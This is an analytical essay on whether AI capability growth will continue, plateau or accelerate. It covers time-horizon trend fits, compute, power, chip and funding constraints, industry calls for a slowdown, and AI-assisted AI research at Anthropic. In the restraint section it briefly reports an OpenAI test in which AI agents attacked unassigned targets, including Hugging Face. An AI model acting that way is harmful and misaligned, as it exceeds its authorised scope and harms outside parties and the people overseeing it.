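Nobody can measure the time horizon to within 10%, so today's data cannot distinguish the last three rows, which include ceilings of about ten working weeks and about 20 years of full-time work. Yet a tenfold higher ceiling delays the midpoint by only about a year. If growth is this fast, a few more years of measurements should rule out many of the ceilings that are possible now.

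METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its data. It sees no sign of slowing, and small differences early in such a curve can lead to very different ceilings.

Epidemiologists faced the same problem in 2020, although they understood epidemics far better than anyone understands AI progress. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) modelled an epidemic in which some healthy people go into confinement, and fitted the model to Spain's daily COVID-19 cases up to 29 March. The model matched the past data well, but its forecasts ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth, with only a 26% chance that the measures then in force would bring infections to a peak. Spain changed the causes just after the forecast by tightening its lockdown on 30 March, and cases peaked around 18 April.

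Better data would not have solved the problem. When Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with error-free artificial data, the growth phase was still consistent with a wide range of futures. They also found that a bend in the curve does not prove that a peak is coming. In their model, confinement bends the curve even when it is too weak to stop the epidemic, in which case slower exponential growth follows. Likewise, a year of slower AI progress would be evidence of a slowdown but little evidence of a plateau.

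How fast progress appears also depends on the unit of measurement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller increase in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. They do not dispute that time horizons measured in hours have grown exponentially. If anything, their result strengthens the case that progress sped up, because frontier models took 21 months to get from 4 minutes to 40, mostly within the range where difficulty changes little, but only 14 months to get from 40 minutes to 12 hours.

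### The Wharton curve

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) tried to find the ceiling by fitting a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. They estimated the curve's midpoint at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

A logistic curve can at most double after its midpoint. The fitted curve reached its midpoint two months before GPT-5 came out. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in the data used for the fit, and the curve fitted the data closely, so its ceiling was about five hours at most.

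The next models exceeded the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data, had already reached nearly five hours in December 2025. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, eleven days after the date on the paper. METR first estimated its horizon at 14.5 hours, then at about 12 after correcting an error in March, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports at least 16 hours, with a 95% range of 8.5 to 55 hours, all of it well above the ceiling.

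Part of the problem was that Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR uses its logarithm. With their method, a curve that gives 8 minutes for GPT-4 instead of 4 has a squared error of 16 there, while being only 10% off for GPT-5 produces a squared error of 188. The few most recent models therefore almost entirely determined the curve's shape, and a short run of roughly equal gains in minutes was enough to produce a midpoint.

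The paper also contains a more interesting model, which critics of the single curve tend to leave out. It multiplies a system's basic ability by a boost from reasoning to get its horizon, and each factor follows its own S-curve. The estimated midpoints are November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattens afterwards, so the AI systems released in early 2026 did not refute it.

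It has fared badly since. Even allowing for its uncertainty, GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is far above what either side projected. METR's old exponential, which doubled every seven months, was also too slow.

Ge and colleagues prove a theorem explaining how a series of S-curves can look like one exponential. They multiply k logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. Each curve contributes its full growth rate before its midpoint and almost nothing afterwards, so total growth falls step by step as the curves level off and stops after the last one. In this simple version, growth can slow but never speed up. A speed-up like AI's requires a new advance, such as reasoning in 2024. How long the trend lasts then depends on how often such advances occur, which we can't learn by fitting a curve to past scores.

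The three researchers wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it were. They did not present their own curves as a firm forecast. Their algebra supports the point about fragility, since the data of early 2026 could not exclude a ceiling at 50 or 500 hours. The mistake was to infer a particular ceiling from the same data, and the failure of that ceiling does not rule out the others.

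### A real plateau and a series of false ones

Aircraft speed is a clear case of a trend that stopped. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the rise in the speed record as a series of three or four engine generations, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better type replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h, and that record has stood since 1976 because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one. The trend was about 70 years old in 1976, so Gott's rule would have given it a 12.5% chance of ending within ten years. An engineer who knew the engines or an economist familiar with the budgets could have made a better estimate.

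Yearly solar power installations, by contrast, kept growing even though edition after edition of the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report, projected that they would level off. The essay reproduces a chart of these projections. The United Nations made a similar error with falling birth rates, repeatedly projecting that the decline would soon ease in countries where it continued.

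All these trends had to flatten eventually, but the solar and birth-rate forecasters repeatedly and wrongly predicted that the flattening would start right away. A forecaster who expects AI to plateau needs a reason why it would happen now rather than in five years, and the existence of limits doesn't explain the timing.

### The record of 53 technologies

An essayist can choose cases like these to suit an argument, so a larger sample is worth more. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to milk and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They model the logarithm of cost, y, as a *random walk with drift*:

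y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. In a random walk, each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks accumulate. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the data instead expects costs to return to the line after a shock.

The forecast simply extends the average change of the past m years. Looking τ years ahead, the variance of its error is roughly

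K² (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from new shocks during the forecast period, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated average. With seven years of data, the typical forecast error is about 1.1K after one year, 2.5K after four years and 4.9K after ten.

Farmer and Lafond then tested the formula by making forecasts from each past year for each technology, using only the six preceding years of data. They forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts to check. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, once it allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next. Without that allowance, the predicted squared errors were about half the actual ones.

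Progress showed no significant tendency to fall short of the forecasts or exceed them up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons it was slightly slower than forecast, though there is little data that far out. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. Forecasts also improved with longer histories, at least up to 16 years, which is a reason not to discard AI's record before 2024 or 2025 whenever the pace seems to change.

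The formula allows a rough calculation for AI. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster were also more erratic, with K rising by about three quarters of a point for each extra point of yearly improvement. If AI behaved like a fast-improving member of this group, with seven years of data and the same carry-over of shocks, there would be about a 20% chance of less than half the expected progress over the next four years, including about a 7% chance of no progress at all, and about a 20% chance of more than one and a half times the expected progress. Gott's rule gives a similar amount of uncertainty, with a 36% chance that the trend ends, either by speeding up or slowing down.

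Forecasting from effort instead of time would probably not reduce the uncertainty much. *Wright's law*, for example, says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on this law with forecasts based on time alone, and finds that their errors are mostly in the same direction and similar in size.

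The 7% is probably too low for a lasting halt. The random walk has no ceiling, so a stall in the model is just a run of bad luck, after which normal progress resumes. The sample also favours trends that continued. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement over their whole record, which could include some that improved for a while and then stalled. Of the remaining 53, 39 are chemicals and metals, and many of those records come from a book published in 1972, so any later plateau is missing. The data also measure cost, which can keep falling long after a product's performance stops improving.

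## What could slow or stop AI progress?

How long a trend has lasted is a poor guide to when it will end, but researchers can measure some of what drives AI progress. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe three of these drivers in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*. Each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power (*compute*) as it did the year before. Spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold a year. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Multiplied together, these give roughly 11-fold annual growth in *effective compute*, which the report rounds down to tenfold.

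Shortages of chips or electricity, or a loss of investor confidence, would slow the growth of hardware. If good ideas became harder to find, algorithms would improve more slowly. Effective compute could keep growing but produce smaller gains in capability, either because training data ran short or because skills learned in training failed to carry over to other tasks. Finally, companies or governments could slow progress on purpose.

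### What happens if compute grows more slowly

The multiplication above treats hardware and algorithms as independent. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that they are linked, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. If so, slower growth in compute would slow AI progress both directly and by slowing the development of better algorithms.

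In their model, Y is METR's 50% time horizon, C is the compute used for training and A is algorithmic efficiency. The horizon depends on effective compute, the product of A and C:

Y = F(A · C)

Algorithmic efficiency improves according to a standard equation from the economics of research,

dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · E^λ

where E is the compute used for experiments and k is a constant. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly as algorithms improve.

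Now let g( ) stand for a quantity's proportional growth rate, and let ε be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The first equation then gives

g(Y) = ε · [g(C) + g(A)].

Dividing the second equation by A gives g(A) = k · E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, this fraction settles at a constant value. Whenever A grows too slowly, the fraction rises and A speeds up, and whenever A grows too fast, the fraction falls and A slows down. At the constant value, the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so λ · g(E) = β · g(A), or

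g(A) = (λ/β) · g(E).

If companies divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, C and E both grow at the same rate g as total compute. Substituting this into the equation for g(Y) gives

g(Y) = ε · (1 + λ/β) · g.

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so ε must have been roughly constant too. If ε stays constant, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth.

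Whitfill and colleagues put ε at about 0.45 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, if compute quadruples every year, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to METR's long-run figure of seven months. If compute only doubled every year, the horizon would double every 13.6 months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, so if ε is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, which spanned about four orders of magnitude of compute. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider the test decisive, since it covers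 only two families and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

One projection uses OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then not reach 50% reliability on tasks that take a person a month until 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. It would reach 80% reliability on them seven years later than on that trend. Harder milestones would slip further because more of the progress towards them would have to happen during the slow years. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays would be much longer, and even the ability to do week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

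Frontier models have since improved much faster than this. GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about one working week in November 2026. Had horizons doubled every seven months from GPT-5, they would have reached that level in early 2028. A horizon of one month of work is two more doublings away, so frontier models would reach it in early 2028 even if each doubling took seven months again.

Progress has also been faster than the formula predicts. Under the formula, a doubling time of 3.6 months would require compute to grow about 14-fold a year, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year and projects similar growth for 2026. Something besides total compute must have sped up progress, unless the new horizon estimates are badly wrong. That weakens the claim of strict proportionality, but it doesn't show that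 a compute slowdown would be harmless, because none has happened yet.

The model's result depends on the assumption that neither human nor AI research labour limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues relax this assumption for human researchers. If labour accounts for two thirds of the research input and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could matter far more, because their number could grow much faster than a company's staff. The model assumes there will be no *software-only singularity*, in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster without more hardware.

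### When the growth of compute could slow

So far, the leading AI companies have grown faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, or 10–15% of the world's working AI compute. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the total between them. Much of the rest goes to tasks such as recommending posts and advertisements.

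This headroom could run out within a few years. In Epoch's illustration, Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, around 2030. The headroom would run out sooner if other developers grew as fast.

After that, frontier developers could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling it each year would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, almost 8% of the present world economy. Epoch thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. It does not expect progress to stop at that point, since chips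 would still improve and companies could still train new models.

Construction times could slow growth earlier. xAI built the first stage of its Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Epoch AI found that one to two years was more typical and that Meta's much larger Hyperion site would take four to five, but later found that companies can build gigawatt-scale sites in two years or less (Epoch AI, 2025). If each tenfold increase in size takes longer to build than the last, growth per year must fall. Longer construction also means companies have to commit money earlier, when they know less about future demand. The largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so longer construction times have not yet slowed its growth.

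### Electricity and chips

In 2024, electricity looked like the first physical limit AI progress would reach. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined power, chip manufacturing, data and latency (delays inside very large computing systems) and concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch's related finding that companies could probably get the chips and capital they needed but might run short of power by 2030.

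The evidence from 2026 is more mixed, because shortages have arrived earlier than that but have not stopped the largest projects. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. Computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, which implies that each watt delivers about 43% more computing every year, close to the 40% that Epoch reports for AI hardware in general.

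AI's future power needs are large compared with today's supply. Epoch AI projects that the largest single training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, while all the world's AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity in late 2025. Anthropic has estimated that the American AI industry will need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028.

In the United States, the main difficulty is connecting to the grid. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) reports that the median new power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. In Texas, data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts were waiting to connect in October 2025, far more than the state grid's record demand of 85.9 gigawatts. Many requests are speculative or duplicates, so the queue exaggerates real demand, but it still delays serious projects.

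Companies can get around the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power. When xAI opened its data centre in Memphis, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so it installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. This is harder on a large scale. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025 and manufacturers are struggling to keep up, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A site without a grid connection also needs 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and swings in demand. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030.

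The IEA's central projection is that AI data centres' electricity use will triple between 2025 and 2030, growing about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, the compute in use would grow about 1.7-fold a year. This estimate is probably too low, because the same method gives 2.1-fold growth for 2025, when Epoch estimates that the world's AI compute tripled. One reason for the gap is that chips installed late in a year use little electricity in that year. Even so, the projection implies clearly slower growth in total compute before 2030. Frontier developers could avoid this slowdown for a while by increasing their share of the total.

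Chips have become a tighter limit than Epoch AI expected. The IEA expects the current shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027. According to Epoch AI, the price of renting AI chips was about 30% higher in May 2026 than at the start of the year. Higher prices hurt smaller users first, so the shortage may speed up the concentration of compute in a few companies before it slows progress on the most advanced models. China is much further behind the US in compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

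### Money

The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected this to rise a further 75% in 2026. The companies can no longer pay such sums from their own funds, so the pace of construction now depends on whether investors expect a good return.

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. But its compute spending was also doubling, to about $6 billion a quarter. That is $24 billion a year, which would take more than half of that revenue before salaries and other costs. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Developers spending at this rate depend on fast revenue growth to justify the compute they have already agreed to buy.

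Investors were still willing to pay on 19 November, when Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares, the most any company has raised that way, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). That would cover more than three years of its compute bill at the spring rate, but much less if the bill keeps doubling.

If funding dried up, the chips already installed would keep working. The table gives rough estimates of how fast total compute would grow if spending stayed flat, halved or stopped after 2026. They assume that the world's AI compute triples in 2026, that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year as the year before, and that no chips wear out. The figures in brackets show the growth rate of the time horizon implied by Whitfill's formula, as a percentage of its rate when compute triples every year.

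| Spending after 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2026 | 2.0-fold (63%) | 1.75-fold (51%) | 1.6-fold (45%) |
| Half as much | 1.5-fold (37%) | 1.5-fold (37%) | 1.5-fold (37%) |
| None | No growth (0%) | No growth (0%) | No growth (0%) |

Even if spending halved, AI progress would slow but not stagnate, continuing at more than a third of the earlier rate. The zeros in the last row are too low because the formula describes only the long run. With a fixed amount of compute for experiments, A^β grows linearly under the equation for algorithms, so algorithms keep improving, but at a falling percentage rate.

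The result also depends on how closely algorithmic progress is tied to compute. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year regardless of hardware, halving the spending would leave effective compute growing at 68% of its earlier rate instead of 37%. A severe slump would probably slow algorithmic progress in ways that neither calculation includes, for example if companies laid off their researchers.

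Existing AI would also keep getting cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the compute cost of running a given AI system at least fourfold a year, even if investment stops growing. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. This assumes that chips and algorithms keep improving at their usual pace, which is less likely in a slump. Even so, a funding collapse would harm the development of the next generation of models more than the use of existing ones.

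### Data, ideas and the reach of current methods

The supply of good human writing grows much more slowly than compute. If it ran short, developers would have to keep enlarging their models without adding new text, which would probably reduce the gain from each extra unit of compute. Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text, so the largest had the least text relative to its size. Whitfill and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the flattening among the largest models. When they adjusted for it, the share of variation explained rose from 91% to 95%, but some signs of flattening remained.

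Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome a data shortage fairly smoothly by letting models learn from their own attempts at tasks, in simulations and in the real world. Reasoning models already learn partly in this way. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that headlines in late 2024 declared scaling dead, and that many people found GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointing. Yet overall progress continued, because developers could already improve models by training them on reasoning instead.

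Practice works best, though, when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. If the skills learned there don't carry over to work that is hard to check, AI could keep improving at software while levelling off at tasks such as management or choosing research questions. METR's finding that models designed no useful new tests of AI for its staff is consistent with this. But the steep rise in scores on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that models do learn some things that carry over to new problems. Because those puzzles are easy to score, they are only weak evidence about work that is hard to check.

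A plateau of this kind would be easy to miss. Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can score, so an index built from them could keep rising after AI had stopped improving at much of the work people do. Nobody can reliably predict when such a plateau would happen. Genewein and colleagues think current methods could reach their natural limits by the end of the decade, or progress could continue without major obstacles until then.

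Researchers show no clear sign of running out of ideas. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% range of 2-fold to 37-fold. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates of 3- to 6-fold and attribute the gains mostly to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

However, these gains came while compute for experiments was also growing very fast. With λ/β at 0.95, each doubling of efficiency takes slightly more than a doubling of experimental compute. So ideas could be getting harder to find even while efficiency improves at a steady rate, and this would become visible only once compute growth slowed.

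### Deliberate restraint

In 2026, some of the people who run the leading AI companies began to call for slower progress. The most prominent call came on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports his two main reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, which could make progress too fast to control. The second was that, in a test by OpenAI, a group of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share code.

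Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wanted AI development to slow but not stop. He argued that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, letting American companies coordinate on safety, and seeking an agreement that included authoritarian countries such as China. He also suggested a possible speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI.

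Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed within hours with an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei calling for an AI slowdown. Demis Hassabis of Google also agreed and linked the essay to his proposal for an industry standards body, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών της τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση*. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the American government to help pace automated AI development.

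President Donald Trump rejected calls for an AI slowdown within days. He told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. According to Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, argued that companies can move fast and stop when a particular product seems unsafe, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that legal liability and customers' demand for trustworthy AI already give companies good reasons to invest in safety. Huang has a commercial interest in avoiding a slowdown, which could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

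A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to its rivals, so each has a reason to continue even if all of them would prefer a slower race. The investor Gene Munster therefore expected almost no effect, like a car slowing from 200 miles an hour to 195 (Asianet Newsable, *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs*, 2026). A binding agreement could solve this, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so Amodei asked the government for a limited exemption. The entrepreneur Jack Dorsey objected that limits negotiated by the leading laboratories could protect their commercial advantage. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists global competition and the pursuit of profit as further obstacles.

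The companies have since taken some steps on their own. OpenAI said it would not list its shares in 2026 while it continued its safety work. On 30 November, Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from improving capabilities to safety and related work. Smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic says it will extend the delay if its security is not good enough by January.

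Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 in the ten weeks after the first essay. The delay is probably real, since a false statement to investors would carry legal risks, but it has not yet affected what customers can buy.

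A six-week pause in pretraining is a small delay relative to the trend. At METR's latest rate, a frontier six weeks behind schedule has a time horizon about 23% shorter than it would otherwise have. The pause affects only one company and one stage of training, so the effect on the whole frontier should be smaller. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's view that the delay is still substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

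A one-time delay postpones progress without changing its later speed, but a waiting period for every new model could slow the pace of progress. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones, and Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from all frontier developers. If a generation of models took six months and the rule added two months, progress would be a quarter slower. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

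Current proposals to restrain AI development would at most slow progress. Restraint could cause a plateau only if it were much stricter and covered every country able to build frontier AI. Zvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead. But a serious accident could change the politics quickly.

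Many forecasts leave out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. An extrapolation of METR's trend assumes that developers will keep trying as hard as before, Whitfill's equations have no term for a deliberate slowdown, and Genewein and colleagues exclude legal and regulatory limits from their projections. A slowdown is therefore somewhat more likely, and a continued rise somewhat less likely, than these forecasts imply.

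### Could progress stop at human level?

Genewein and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI progress levels off near human intelligence. Most of the limits above would stop progress at that level only by coincidence, because chip production, power grid capacity and investors' patience don't depend on how intelligent humans are.

Training data could limit AI progress. A model that only imitates human writing might well level off near the ability of the best writers. Models that learn from practice don't face the same limit, and they have already surpassed people on some problems. For example, Genewein and colleagues note that AI has proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

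A halt below human level is easier to explain than a halt at human level, because AI could run into a limit while it still depended on people for the research needed to overcome it. If AI could do everything a human researcher does, companies could run many copies at once to work on the same obstacle. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to something far more capable: more compute, new methods, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves itself. For progress to stop around human level, all four would have to fail at about the same point.

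Progress could slow sharply just above human level, because power lines and chip factories take years to build even if AI designs them. Human level is also not a single point, since today's AI surpasses experts at some tasks and fails at others that most people find easy. A plateau could preserve this unevenness for a long time.

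## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas for the next models. If a better model does more of this work, its successor arrives sooner and can do even more. Researchers call this feedback loop *recursive self-improvement*, although The Indian Express uses the term only for AI that designs its successor without human help. In the extreme case, an *intelligence explosion*, each new model takes less time to develop than the last until AI far surpasses people.

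Using AI to develop better AI won't necessarily make progress accelerate. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Progress speeds up only if the extra research that AI makes possible outweighs this rising difficulty.

### A loop that fades and a loop that grows

Suppose AI improves in equal steps, such as doublings of algorithmic efficiency. After each step, researchers get s times as much done per month as before, but the next step takes d times as much work as the last one. Each step therefore takes d/s times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if s is greater than d and slows down if s is smaller.

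The numbers in the table are invented. The first step takes 12 months, and each later step needs 50% more work than the one before it, so d is 1.5.

| Step | Work needed | Months without a loop (s = 1) | Months with a weak loop (s = 1.25) | Months with a strong loop (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 18 | 14.4 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 27 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 40.5 | 20.7 | 5.1 |
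| 5 | 5.1 | 60.8 | 24.9 | 3.8 |
| Total | | 158 | 89 | 37 |

With the weak loop, five steps take 89 months instead of 158, yet each step still takes longer than the last. AI can therefore make its own development much faster than it would be without AI's help, even while progress slows down. With the strong loop, the steps get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would take only 12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months. No real process could keep following that rule, because better ideas can't keep shortening training runs and chip deliveries indefinitely.

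Companies also hire people and buy chips, which raises research output without help from AI. If this adds another 20% per step to the weak loop, s becomes 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5, and progress holds steady. Progress would fade again once hiring and chip purchases slowed, much as it does in the compute-limited model of Whitfill and colleagues.

Their equation also gives the condition in a more general form. Let A again be algorithmic efficiency, and let R be total research effort, including both labour and compute for experiments. Then

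g(A) = k · R^λ / A^β.

If every 1% gain in A raises R by φ%, R grows in proportion to A^φ, and so

g(A) ∝ A^(λφ − β).

Growth speeds up if φ is greater than β/λ. The estimate of 0.95 for λ/β puts that threshold at about 1.05. If companies stop adding compute, and labour and compute matter equally, so that R is the square root of their product, then labour would have to become about 2.1% more productive for every 1% gain in algorithms for growth to speed up. That is 4.3 times as productive for every doubling. This is only an illustration, since the 0.95 describes experimental compute and not research effort as a whole, but it shows how demanding the condition is for a loop that runs without new hardware.

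### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how the loop works in practice comes from one company, Anthropic. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The staff saw internal figures on training, compute and staffing, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

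METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only statistical uncertainty. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled on well-defined tasks, but it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

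The estimate depends partly on models that outsiders cannot test, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic earlier published an estimate of 1.7 in the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae attributes the difference between the two estimates to METR's use of data from the newer models.

Anthropic uses more training compute every year, but METR is confident that faster growth in this compute did not cause the acceleration. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, but METR doubts that any of these could have sustained it for so long. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

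That 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. AI would then account for about 38% of its present progress (0.72 of 1.9). This assumes the effects of different causes add up, which they may not, because a breakthrough in training can also make AI a better research assistant.

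Some of the evidence for the 80% is public. The faster pace began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Anthropic's researchers report large gains in their own areas, and one said colleagues could find promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. By Anthropic's count, the share of its research work that Claude did from start to finish, under human supervision, rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August. Most of Claude's help still consists of assisting human researchers.

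In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster to the same degree. For example, a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

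METR also looked for anything that would stop the acceleration within the next 12 months and found no major obstacle in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments. It isn't confident about this because its view of the obstacles changed several times as new information came in. It also looked only a year ahead, and several of the limits on chips and electricity would matter most towards 2030.

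### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledges that researchers on both sides are unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the two points that matter most for the loop: the share of the acceleration due to AI and the absence of obstacles.

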